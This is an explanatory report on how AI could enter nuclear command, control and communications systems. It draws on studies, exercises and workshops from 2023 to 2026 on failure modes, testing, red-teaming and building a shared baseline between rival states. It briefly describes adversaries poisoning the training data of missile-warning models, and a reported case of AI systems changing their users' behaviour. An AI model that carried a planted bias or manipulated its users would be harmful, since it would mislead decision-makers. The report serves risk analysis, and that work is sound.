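# Joint red-teaming and shared analysis of the risks AI brings to nuclear weapons

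## How AI enters nuclear weapons systems, and what a shared baseline means

Nuclear weapons depend on a network of satellites, radars, computers, radios and people that detects attacks, informs leaders and carries their orders to the forces. States have started to use artificial intelligence (AI) in this network, and use it much more in the ordinary military and intelligence systems around it. Since about 2023, governments, AI companies and research institutes have been working together to understand how this could go wrong. They hold crisis exercises and expert workshops, run simulations, test AI models and review the safeguards on the weapons themselves. Much of the interest is in whether rival states could do some of this work jointly, or at least accept the same findings as a starting point.

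Older ways of managing nuclear danger have weakened. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. In May the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years ended without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests there is some hope for agreement on AI. It notes that concern about the technology has already produced modest cooperation, and that states may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons.

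### From sensor to order

The American system is the best documented, and *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows it through an imagined Russian first strike. Infrared satellites would probably detect the heat of the rocket motors first, and ground radars would then track the missiles. American practice requires warning from independent kinds of sensor, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. Officers first assess the warning data in conferences over secure lines. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference confirms the details and coordinates a response, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. There may be 15 to 30 minutes for all this if a missile comes from another continent, and only a few minutes if it comes from a submarine.

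The president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, proves his identity with a code card and chooses among prepared options. The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted message and sends it over several radio and satellite links at once. Crews check that the message is genuine, and two people must act together to carry it out. Most of the weapons also have electronic locks that open only with an authorised code. Some of these steps slow the process on purpose. Hays points out that the locks leave a last moment for human oversight, which conflicts with software that engineers have tuned for speed.

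Writers often conflate NC2 and NC3, two terms that Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wants kept distinct. NC2, nuclear command and control, is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces by those entitled to it. American doctrine divides it into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces afterwards (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). NC3, nuclear command, control and communications, is the means of exercising that authority, including equipment, communications, procedures and staff. For example, a president who weighs whether to retaliate is exercising NC2, while the satellite that reported the launch and the radio that will carry the order are part of NC3.

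Shanahan (2026), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, concedes that the distinction between nuclear equipment and the president's use of his authority could fairly have seemed pedantic to officials of other nuclear states, none of which organises these things quite as the United States does. The paper argues that the distinction now matters because frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) can affect the two in different ways. A bad model in a satellite's data processing is an equipment fault, whereas a chatbot that helps an adviser summarise the president's options touches no nuclear equipment but still bears on how the president uses his authority. The boundary of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is hard to draw in any case, because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger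 number of conventional networks and sensors feed into them or could do so.

Every part of the system must satisfy what Hays calls the always/never rule. Weapons must always work exactly as the president orders (positive control), and nobody must ever be able to use them without that order (negative control). Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. If operators make a warning system more sensitive, it will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. A lock that opens faster helps a crew with a genuine order, but also anyone with a forged one. So an engineer who reports that an AI tool makes nuclear command "faster" must still show which half of the rule it supports and how much it weakens the other.

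### Eight places where AI could go

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records a roundtable held in Washington on 10 February 2026. More than 60 participants from government, industry, research and philanthropy sorted the possible uses of AI in nuclear systems into eight areas. Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a background paper that ranks many of the same uses by risk. In the table below, "proposed" marks a use that the participants or Long describe as possible rather than existing.

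| Area | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulating how warheads age | Proposed, as an extension of decades of computer simulation |
| Situation monitoring | Sorting satellite images; combining infrared and radar data on a suspected launch | In use for images; in development for missile warning |
| Decision-making | Offering a president courses of action with their pros and cons | Proposed |
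| Planning | Drafting a strike plan or checking its targets | In use for the image analysis behind targeting; the rest proposed |
| Communications | Finding a new route for a message when jamming blocks the usual one | Proposed |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Predicting when an antenna will fail | Proposed |
| Force management | Scheduling spare parts and crew training | Proposed |
| Force direction | Picking a replacement when a missile fails at launch; at the extreme, launching with no human order | Proposed; the United States and China have rejected the extreme |

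The best-established current use of AI is in analysing satellite images. There are now too many for human analysts to handle, so the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency does much of the initial processing with machine learning. Long notes that much American targeting, including nuclear targeting, relies on these images. Missile warning has used automation for far longer. Radars in the 1950s used computers to filter their returns, and satellites in the 1970s recognised the infrared signature of a rocket plume without human help.

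Newer tools are planned or in development. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to find threats. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, add NC3 cybersecurity as a use of AI, which has no separate row in the table. They also report that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to ordinary planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

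Experts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear weapons systems. Participants at the roundtable assumed that parts of NC3 already contain AI. Five months earlier, Shanahan had found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state even intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Hays, writing between the two, describes the United States as exploring AI without having explicitly decided to use it at the critical points. Most of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. A definition that includes pattern-recognition software covers warning satellites from fifty years ago, while one limited to modern models inside certified nuclear equipment may not cover any existing system.

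### How it could go wrong

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system, or the people using it, can go wrong. Seven matter most here:

- False alarm: software takes space debris or a reflection of the sun for a missile.
- Missed attack: a model that learned from records of ordinary ballistic missiles fails to recognise a glide vehicle on an unfamiliar path.
- Data poisoning: an adversary slips doctored records into the data a warning model learns from, so that one type of launch looks harmless.
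- Automation bias: officers accept a confident assessment from the machine and never ask the radar site what it sees.
- Shortened decision time: software produces strike options so fast that advisers feel they must choose before a diplomatic message has had time to arrive.
- Several safeguards failing from one cause: satellites and radars are meant to check each other, but a single model processes the data of both and gets both wrong.
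- Two sides' systems reacting to each other: one side's software reads missile movements as preparation for war and recommends a higher alert, which the other side's software reads in the same way.

Several of these risks are older than AI. In 1979 a training tape set off a false warning at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Officers held a threat assessment conference but did not escalate to a missile attack conference. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, which Hays cites as an example of what happens when a fast automated system leaves too little time for deliberation. AI matters mainly because it could make such errors more common, harder to see, or more likely to occur together.

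Shanahan describes how errors could spread between systems. A small error in one model becomes the input of the next, stress and lack of time make people less likely to question it, and an adversary who understands the sequence of models can feed it forged video or tailored disinformation. The rule about independent sensors is meant to stop errors from spreading this way, but it offers less protection if software merges the data before a human sees the sources separately. Hays raises a related problem with the large constellations of cheaper satellites that the United States is now launching. The older warning satellites have passed a strict nuclear certification, and their signal alone might be enough to wake the president. Nobody has settled how much weight to give data from the uncertified satellites, or how to certify a model that combines data from both kinds.

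All seven failures concern weapons that a state already has. The risk that AI could help someone acquire a nuclear weapon is separate, and work on one does little for the other. A model might give dangerous information to someone who would misuse it, and preventing that is up to the company that trains the model. Long doubts that AI alone changes much. He argues that designing weapons with AI takes data from past nuclear tests, so the oldest nuclear powers stand to gain most, though China could be an exception if it obtained such data or resumed full-scale testing. His argument is about states and weapon design, so it leaves open how much a model might help a small group that wanted a crude device.

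### Launch authority or belief

Public discussion tends to start with a machine that launches on its own, and some specialists also rank that risk first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* rates automated retaliation as highly risky and advises states to avoid it. Soviet leaders built something close to it, a semi-automated system called Perimetr, because they had no clear line of succession and did not trust their commanders with the power to launch. Once someone had switched it on and certain conditions were met, Perimetr would enable a launch without further orders from the leadership. Long can imagine a ruler with the same fears today wanting an AI copy of himself as his successor.

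AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* dismisses the scenario, arguing that no political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life. It argues that this is why Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed so easily in 2024 that humans should keep that decision. This seems right about leaders who expect to be alive when the decision comes. But the Soviet leadership did hand over a good part of it with Perimetr, which was meant for the case where they were dead.

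In a speech in September 2026, Shanahan argues that the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions, acts in the world on people's behalf, and changes the information around commanders, "shaping what commanders believe to be true". His 2025 article describes one way AI could affect nuclear planning indirectly. An analyst uses a language model for a non-nuclear assessment, that assessment feeds into a broader one, and a line from it ends up in nuclear planning with no indication of where it came from. He would require officials to disclose any such use. In the speech, he also warns of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. The term fits a situation in which the software has helped shape every account of events that people have, so they have nothing independent to check it against.

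Shanahan has the stronger argument for most purposes. Launch authority for AI is a single power that a government can renounce in a sentence, and Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow, though without formal commitments so far. AI can influence what decision-makers believe by many routes, most of them through systems not labelled nuclear, and no government has published a list of them. The evidence is still thin, because the argument rests more on how organisations work than on cases. Agahi offers one case from conventional war. During the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026, in which the US military used AI to help identify targets, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Agahi reads it as a warning about trusting such assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The case is quite different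 from a nuclear decision, and it does not show how much the software contributed.

The choice between the two views affects what is worth testing. If launch authority were the main danger, a promise and a way to verify it would address most of the risk. If the danger lies in what commanders believe, testers have to put people and software together under pressure and observe what the people come to believe.

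### Uses that reduce risk

Banning all AI from nuclear weapons systems would give up some safety benefits. Software that compares a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles could rule out false alarms, and software that monitors the sensors could tell operators that a warning comes from a faulty instrument. Technical faults have caused several of the false alarms on record. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits for the weapons' safety, security and maintenance, provided that humans keep making the critical judgements. Long thinks current image analysis may help prevent mistakes like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. He also thinks that AI used for early warning could raise a false alarm, but that the added risk is probably modest compared with that of the semi-automated system already in place. He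 gives no figures for either risk, and only testing could settle the claim.

The same AI capability can reduce nuclear risk or increase it, depending on how it is used. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* contrasts two uses of AI. Processing satellite and radar data faster could give leaders more time. Finding another country's hidden forces could make that country doubt it would be able to strike back after an attack, and lead it to build more weapons. Even the extra time is uncertain. The president gets the minutes saved in processing only if procedure reserves them for deliberation, and a military that prizes speed may use them to act sooner. One panellist at the February roundtable argued for responding more slowly to a possible escalation, because delay leaves room for diplomacy.

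### What each kind of test examines

The methods in this field differ mostly in what they test. In a model evaluation, researchers test an AI model by itself, setting it questions or tasks and scoring the results. In red-teaming, people test defences by deliberately attacking or stressing a system, plan or assumption to find its weaknesses before an opponent or an accident exposes them. The target can be a piece of software or a whole chain of command. The roundtable's organisers included joint red-teaming, in which two or more organisations do this together, among the options they proposed.

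A tabletop exercise tests human judgement and procedure. Participants play assigned roles in a moderated discussion and make decisions as a fictional crisis unfolds. A wargame tests how opposing sides interact. Players compete under set rules, and each side's decisions change the other's position. A fail-safe review is an official examination of how a state protects its nuclear weapons and their supporting systems against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It is the only one of the five methods that has to examine the actual weapons and systems, and only the state that owns them can conduct one in full. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for a new generation of these reviews, covering AI, in every country with nuclear weapons.

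No testing method makes up for the weaknesses of the others. Participants at the roundtable called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, and wanted evaluators to test the humans and software together. A good score for the model alone doesn't show whether an officer will misread its output. Exercises include the officer, but they use invented data and involve no real fear. Shanahan considers wargames and tabletop exercises crucial but insufficient, because no existing simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

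### Four parts of a baseline

A baseline understanding consists of the facts, definitions, failure modes and test methods that all parties accept as a starting point, whatever else they dispute. Parties may well agree on some of these four parts without agreeing on the others.

Shared terms are the most modest kind of shared baseline. Two governments have them when "early warning", "decision support" and "human control" mean the same things to both, and when both would agree on whether a piece of software counts as AI. The roundtable found that even Americans lack shared terms among themselves. Policymakers often do not know what current models can do, and AI developers often do not know how nuclear operations work. Several speakers called this a translation problem. Murphy reached much the same conclusion in *Two Black Boxes* after a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with mid-career security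 professionals, and calls for shared literacy between policymakers and AI developers.

A shared list of failure modes requires a little more, since each state has to acknowledge that its own systems could fail in these ways, though not that they have. The seven above could serve as a draft. The two sides agree only if they accept the same entries and mean the same mechanism by each. An entry such as "loss of human control" is too vague, because both sides could accept it while meaning different things.

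With shared test methods, each party could run tests at home and the others would know how to interpret the results. Perry World House sees AI's commercial origins as an advantage because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to a secret military programme. This advantage applies to general-purpose models but much less to nuclear equipment, because the American rules for certifying NC3 systems are classified and rivals therefore cannot read or adopt them.

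Facts about what is deployed are the hardest part of a shared baseline to establish, and perhaps the most useful. Shanahan warns that the perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command, or considering loosening human oversight, could be destabilising whether or not it is true. Yet well-informed Americans, working from public sources, describe their own country's systems in ways that are hard to reconcile, and a Russian or Chinese analyst has even less information. A government can agree on terms, failure modes and test methods while disclosing almost nothing about its forces, but saying which AI tools it uses, and where, in its warning and command systems would give an adversary information that might help in attacking them.

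## Exercises and workshops with engineers and nuclear officials, 2023 to 2026

Much of the joint work so far has been between professions rather than between rival countries. Between 2023 and 2026, three American organisations brought together AI engineers and nuclear officials to consider how AI could fail in nuclear command. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank with ties to Silicon Valley and Washington, ran a crisis exercise and later a large workshop. CNA, a research organisation that works mostly for the US government, held two workshops about the nuclear forces of 2035. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held two roundtables.

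### A crisis among four invented countries

IST called its exercise BOUNDAR(ies) and published the results in February 2023. The US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the project, and Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, helped with the research. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise and the roundtables and workshops that IST held around it. Participants in the project included senior staff of the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, as well as leading AI researchers, particularly from the AI safety community. The study doesn't give the number of players, and it leaves them unnamed because they met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

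Players acted as national security advisers to an executive during a crisis that involved four fictional countries. The designers wanted them to make decisions with something at stake, since general discussions of policy rarely force anyone to choose. The scenarios differed in how far the conflict had escalated, and each level added more AI to nuclear command:

- Round 1, integration: the first AI tools go into the nuclear command system.
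- Round 1.5, matching the adversary: a rival has AI tools too, and each side is tempted to match or outdo the other.
- Round 2, data fusion: the tools from round 1 now feed a single combined stream of data.
- Round 3, decision support: the combined stream feeds an algorithm that helps leaders decide.
- Round 3.5, attacks on decision support: the algorithm comes under attack.
- Round 4, targeting: the decision-support system gains tools for choosing targets.

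By round 4, players were looking at targeting advice from a decision algorithm that used merged data from everything installed in round 1. Shanahan describes errors passing from one model to the next through the same kind of chain, and in the exercise the players could object at each step. The merged data stream was realistic. NORAD's Pathfinder system combines more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

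### Whom the players believed

Players trusted human sources of advice more than machine ones. Wehsener and colleagues call this perhaps their most pronounced result, though they did not measure the size of the gap. The players attributed it partly to habit, because officials learn over a career how much to doubt a human source but have no comparable feel for an algorithm's output. They also thought that an analyst, unlike a machine, can explain a judgement. Several players objected that officials probably overrate human intelligence as well.

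This finding deserves some caution because the setting encouraged players to doubt the AI tools. They knew the tools only from the scenarios, and the exercise was about the risks of AI and included researchers whose job is to find fault with AI systems. Although the players trusted the tools too little themselves, they worried about automation bias in other decision-makers, and controlled experiments have found that people trust machines too much. The results of the exercise and the experiments are compatible if people mainly lack a sense of when to trust a system. Some players feared this, and thought leaders might disbelieve a correct warning and accept a false one.

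Engineers and officials used "explainability" to mean different things. Engineers meant a set of technical methods, still quite limited, that make a model's workings easier to inspect. Officials often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. If an engineer reports that a missile-warning model is explainable because a tool can highlight the parts of an image that most affected its classification, an adviser may take this to mean that somebody will be able to tell the president why the model has indicated a launch. They would then discover the misunderstanding during a launch warning, when there is little time to resolve it.

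The two professions also distrusted the fictional systems for different reasons. The AI researchers asked whether such systems could exist as described. The officials were uncomfortable with whatever they found hard to understand and could not tell the realistic systems from the unrealistic ones. This kind of scepticism is worrying because a person who distrusts everything unfamiliar will reject good tools along with bad ones, and may accept a bad one once it has become familiar. Wehsener and colleagues leave open whether officials need to learn more about AI or just need access to an expert.

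Data poisoning frightened the players most when leaders depended on a single system with merged data. They kept asking how they could know an attack had not already happened. Some suggested going back to the last dataset they trusted, and others wondered whether this was technically possible. It would at least require knowing when the poisoning began.

A few players reacted by giving up on the technology for now. They wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems, or to treat the new tools as demonstrations and tell the adversary that the tools were still in development. The adversary would have little reason to believe this and no obvious way to check it.

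### A casualty tool, an escalation tool and a live test

The players assessed two invented targeting tools. They found CasX, an algorithm for reducing casualties, fairly unproblematic, but disagreed sharply about DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation. Some thought DialY would suit a conventional battlefield better, or that it could be useful if it proposed ways of lowering the risk.

The players may have trusted CasX more because its output is easier to check. Analysts can compare a casualty estimate with population data and the known effects of a weapon, while an escalation estimate is a claim about what a foreign leader will think. But the players probably should have examined CasX more closely. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) point out in CNA's project report, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, that AI that reduces the harm from a nuclear strike could make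 leaders more willing to order one.

Players were wary of many of the systems but were willing to leave them on during the crisis so they could compare the outputs with events and learn how accurate the systems were. Some would test a system in a crisis but were not comfortable using it.

There is a reasonable case for doing this. McDonnell and colleagues note that crises and wars are rare, so most of the available training data comes from peacetime, and nobody can be sure how a model will perform when conditions change. A crisis is one of the few chances to find out. But a single crisis supplies very little data, and if no attack comes, it can reveal false alarms but no missed attacks. It's also hard to see how an adviser who has read a warning on the screen could then give advice as if they hadn't.

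A technical expert among the players distinguished between using an algorithm to generate hypotheses, which people still need to check, and using it to verify them, which leads people to treat its output as confirmed. If software flagged a rival's missile brigade as preparing to launch, an analyst would look for other evidence in the first case, but in the second the president would be told of the preparations as fact. The technical players generally found the first role easier to defend. The same code can be used in both roles, so certifying the software alone would not show how people will use its output.

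### Sharing test methods with a rival

Players soon began to worry that a rival in a hurry might skip testing its AI, and that the rival's systems might be as biased as their own or worse. One answer is to encourage the rival to test properly and to give it the means. Better testing would make nuclear command systems more reliable, and so make war by mistake less likely. Common procedures would also let states describe how their systems perform in the same terms. But a state that shares too much could help its rival build better weapons systems, and Wehsener and colleagues describe this trade-off as a constant balancing act.

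The dilemma is probably less severe for some functions than for others. Americans are safer if Russia's warning software raises fewer false alarms, but less safe if a Russian tool gets better at finding American submarines. So the case for sharing is strongest for tests of early warning and weakest for tests of anything that finds targets. Sharing a procedure for measuring how often a system raises false alarms also gives away much less than sharing the test data or the results, which could show an attacker what the system fails to recognise. The technical participants in the IST project believed that states could agree on transparent standards and benchmarks without revealing sensitive methods. They did not try to write such a standard, and doing so would be a good next test of their claim.

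The participants also suggested other confidence-building measures, and IST sorted all of them into four groups: limits on the use of AI, shared standards, better communication in a crisis, and education and collaboration. Each group ranges from small steps to large ones. For communication, the smallest example is an ambassador messaging a counterpart about an incident with an AI weapon, and the largest is a hotline between the American, Russian and Chinese presidents. For testing, the measures range from an American official announcing internal standards for nuclear systems to a multilateral agreement with inspections. Under one proposed norm, states would not poison each other's safety-critical data.

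Wehsener and colleagues conclude that states, companies, universities and non-governmental bodies must collaborate and red-team to create "a baseline understanding of potential AI-nuclear risks". They don't describe how rival states would do this together, and they acknowledge that Russia and China had largely avoided talks about the risks that new technologies pose to deterrence.

### The forces of 2035

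CNA's April 2023 study was for the same State Department bureau but used a different method. McDonnell and colleagues first compiled what they could find in English, Russian and Mandarin about AI in the nuclear operations of the United States, Russia and China. They graded many of the entries with words tied to probabilities, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 per cent, and distinguished uses that a state is exploring from those it is pursuing or has implemented. A probability scale like this would be useful for a shared baseline, because two parties who disagree about a fact could see how far apart their estimates are.

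The team then drew up a plausible list of each country's nuclear forces and AI tools for about 2035, leaving out any use of AI it judged infeasible. In two one-day workshops with the same design, different groups of experts from government, universities and think tanks worked with this list and a loosely sketched conflict. They brainstormed how the three countries' forces might interact, then identified risks and opportunities under separate headings for technical failure, escalation by a badly informed leader and escalation by rational choice. The organisers recorded everyone's ideas, including those of quieter participants, and asked about opportunities as well as risks to avoid pushing people in either direction.

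One risk on the resulting list is missing from most discussions: a nuclear attack that is ordered but fails. The intended victim would learn that its opponent had been willing to deal a devastating blow but unable to, and would have a strong incentive to strike before the opponent could try again. AI could contribute to such a failure if, for example, a tool that maps enemy air defences malfunctions and passes its errors to the software that plans a bomber's route.

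Other risks come from ordinary misunderstandings. For example, a leader asks a model whether an enemy nuclear attack is "likely". The model takes this to mean a probability above 50 per cent and answers yes, but the leader understands the word to mean a higher probability. In another example, a technical fault cuts a headquarters off from some of its warning sensors, and the software flags the silence as a probable attack.

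McDonnell and colleagues treat both too little and too much trust in AI as dangers. Officers who disbelieve a correct picture of the battlefield can choose as badly as officers who believe a false one. The scepticism of the BOUNDAR(ies) players therefore seems less clearly prudent.

The CNA team declined to say whether AI will raise or lower nuclear risk overall. It listed ways AI could reduce the risk, such as making forces more likely to survive an attack or giving leaders more time, and other uses whose effect depends on the details. The team was cautious partly because of an older debate in which scholars tried to predict war from whether the weapons of an era favoured attack or defence. They could never agree on how to classify the weapons. Barbed wire, for example, helps a defender but also helps an attacker hold captured ground.

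For the study, CNA pooled the ideas from its two workshops with its own reading of the literature. It did not report which risks both groups named independently and which only one group named, so readers cannot judge how far the list depends on who was invited.

### Four worlds for 2030

On 10 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) held a day-long workshop in Washington for more than 60 people. IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) lists the participants, who included the director for nuclear command, control and communications in the Pentagon's acquisition office and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio gave introductory remarks, as did Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces.

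The participants discussed four scenarios. The handout, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, explains that the designers started from two uncertainties: how far states will put AI into nuclear command, and what international rules will exist.

| World | AI in nuclear command | International rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Deep, but only humans can order a launch | A declaration begun by the United States and China, which nearly all nuclear-armed states have signed | Human oversight may not hold up when a crisis leaves very little time |
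| AI Arms Race | Deep and fast, with software that updates target lists in real time | None | Errors on one side provoke the other before people can step in |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Non-critical support tasks such as logistics and maintenance | Declarations and reporting | States define "critical function" differently and keep hedging in private |
| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious in the United States and China, aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | None that anyone can enforce | Cautious states feel pressure to give up their restraint |

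For each world, groups first named eight to ten decisions or events that would have to happen before 2030 for it to come about. They then asked how AI would affect three functions: strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting (changing targets as new information arrives). In both stable worlds, states adopt restraint only after near misses involving AI, apparently because the designers found it hard to imagine agreement without them.

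The instructions urged participants not to "fight the scenario", meaning they should suspend disbelief and work within the story. This is a reasonable request, since a group can easily spend the whole day arguing about the premise. But it can also discourage engineers from raising useful doubts. In BOUNDAR(ies), engineers' doubts about whether the tools were realistic led to one of the best findings. The 2025 handout allowed for some of this by asking which uses of AI were missing from each world.

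Mishra and Reiner wrote a technical primer for the workshop and deliberately left out artificial general intelligence and superintelligence to concentrate on narrow AI, meaning software built for one bounded task. This was the kind they found in nuclear command systems at the time. But they also told participants to expect, within four or five years, teams of AI agents that could reason through many steps and draft courses of action in seconds. The line between the narrow tools under discussion and the general ones left out was therefore already unclear. In his later work, Shanahan is most concerned about general-purpose models.

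The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) drew three main lessons from the day (*AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2*, 2025). First, strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions. Second, people from the policy, military and technical communities urgently need war games tailored to AI in nuclear command to test decision-support tools under stress. Third, no existing framework credibly covers how to certify and verify military AI, let alone AI in nuclear systems.

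The first lesson has little evidence behind it, because the designers wrote it into the scenarios when they labelled the two worlds with human control and working rules as stable. Participants could examine how stability might break down in those worlds, but they couldn't test whether human control and rules produce it. A workshop can provide much better evidence for the other two lessons, which report what experienced people said they lacked.

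Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, added that the operators of nuclear command equipment are reluctant to build in powerful new AI because they distrust the quality of the data, and that military purchasing can't keep up with the technology anyway. Yet he expects AI to "seep" over time into warning, message routing, planning and the merging of intelligence. If he is right, there may never be a single decision to adopt AI that officials could review.

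IST then created an executive committee and four working groups, on competition between states, global perspectives, technical development, and norms and governance. The groups met in Washington in May 2026, and IST named their leaders in June (Institute for Security and Technology, *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts*, 2026). That summer, IST staff discussed emerging findings with practitioners at Strategic Command's annual deterrence symposium (Cortino, *IST at STRATCOM*, 2026). IST is also continuing the training programme that included Murphy's week in the Bay Area, and is seeking candidates for a 2027 group (Institute for Security and Technology, *Call for Applications*, 2026). These activities develop people and research plans, but the working groups' announced tasks do not include the war games that the 2025 participants asked for.

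### From missing metrics to joint red-teaming

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) held its first roundtable on 27 February 2025, six weeks before the IST workshop. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that 30 people attended, from the executive branch, Congress, universities, think tanks and funding bodies. The participants knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to put AI into nuclear command. Four of the five main nuclear powers had declared that humans should control nuclear decisions, but the participants found no shared understanding of what this requires in practice.

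The American commitment is hard to interpret. Mishra and Reiner quote Strategic Command's promise to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Executing" is fairly clear, but "informing" might cover only the final briefing or extend to the software that selects which satellite images an analyst sees.

FAS's most practical recommendation was to compare AI with the alternatives before adopting it. For example, supporters often argue that AI would give a president more time to decide, but a change in doctrine or a simpler technical upgrade might give the same extra time at less risk. The participants thought researchers could study this without classified information. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI, and the participants saw this as an opportunity for officials to set conditions before they modernise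 it.

The participants put early warning among the lower-stakes uses. This conflicts with the views of IST's players and the CNA study less than it seems to, because the FAS group had in mind older, rule-based software that combines several streams of data. The group saw more risk once generative AI came into the discussion. The CNA study covered newer systems that interpret what the data means. The risk of using AI in early warning therefore depends on the kind of system.

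Participants in the larger FAS roundtable of February 2026 thought the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons was informative but incomplete. They found that the risk varies widely depending on how AI is used. They thought the most immediate problem was institutional, because testing, communication between the professions and the building of norms all lagged behind the development of new uses. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in a background paper that the usual parallel between computing power and bomb material is weak, because inspectors can say how much uranium or plutonium is significant, but no equivalent amount of computing power marks an AI system as dangerous. He also suggested extending the vetting of people who handle nuclear weapons, since AI systems have reportedly changed their users' behaviour.

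The Federation of American Scientists then listed five policy options. The United States could set explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions; build a special testing regime for nuclear-related AI; start with low-risk uses and require a new review before a tool moves into a more sensitive role; create channels for sharing information; and develop norms step by step without waiting for one comprehensive institution. The information-sharing option includes joint red-teaming, incident reporting, technical briefings, and regular talks that bring in outside experts. These proposals are the organisers' own, based on the discussion and later analysis, and participants did not necessarily endorse them.

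This version of joint red-teaming is narrower than the one in IST's 2023 study, which included states in general. It would connect the US government, AI companies, military operators, national laboratories and outside experts, and involve allies in exchanges on definitions and testing. It is easier to start but still needs willing companies, and FAS mentions the recent dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as an example of what happens when industry and government disagree.

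FAS does not say who would report an incident to whom. Three years earlier, Wehsener and colleagues had suggested a possible model: the information-sharing centres through which organisations warn each other about cybersecurity weaknesses. The best reason for having red teams came from one of their technical participants, who said that no set of verification tools will ever be complete, so somebody has to keep looking for what certification missed.

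### What the format can establish

Mixing the professions was useful because the two meanings of "explainability" came to light when people who understood the word differently had to use it with one another. If IST had sent separate questionnaires to engineers and officials, it would probably have learned that both groups want explainable AI and counted this as agreement. Governments could easily make the same mistake with each other, so a draft list of shared terms would be more reliable if people from each side first had to use the terms to decide something together.

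Wehsener and colleagues believe their results would have been very different without AI researchers among the players, because the researchers knew the right questions to ask. This is plausible, but they did not run the exercise with officials alone, so nobody knows which findings depended on the researchers. CNA's design of two matched workshops would have suited such a test well, because an organiser could invite AI researchers to only one of them.

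Working without classified information let company staff and serving officers talk to one another, but it weakens some of the conclusions. For example, the FAS participants knew of no metrics for AI in nuclear command, but any classified metrics could not have come up in an unclassified discussion. Players also cannot learn from a fictional system how often a real one fails.

The organizers invited participants from a small circle. Shanahan spoke at the 2025 IST workshop, IST's primer acknowledges advice from Herbert Lin and Paul Scharre, and the background reading for the first FAS roundtable cites IST's 2023 study. Similar conclusions from these events therefore don't independently confirm each other. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded both FAS roundtables, and its executive director wrote one of the background papers for the first. These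 ties don't make the findings wrong, but people who attend such events already consider the subject worth their time.

No event included players who represented China or Russia. IST's four fictional countries had American advisers, and at the first FAS roundtable two academic specialists spoke about China's approach. Participants there suggested unofficial talks to educate Chinese experts and broaden their thinking about risk, but the Americans might well have learned something from such talks too. Russian officials would surely have objected to a scenario in which Russia is one of the reckless states. Their objections could have been useful, since a list of failure modes written only by Americans may leave out the ones that others fear most.

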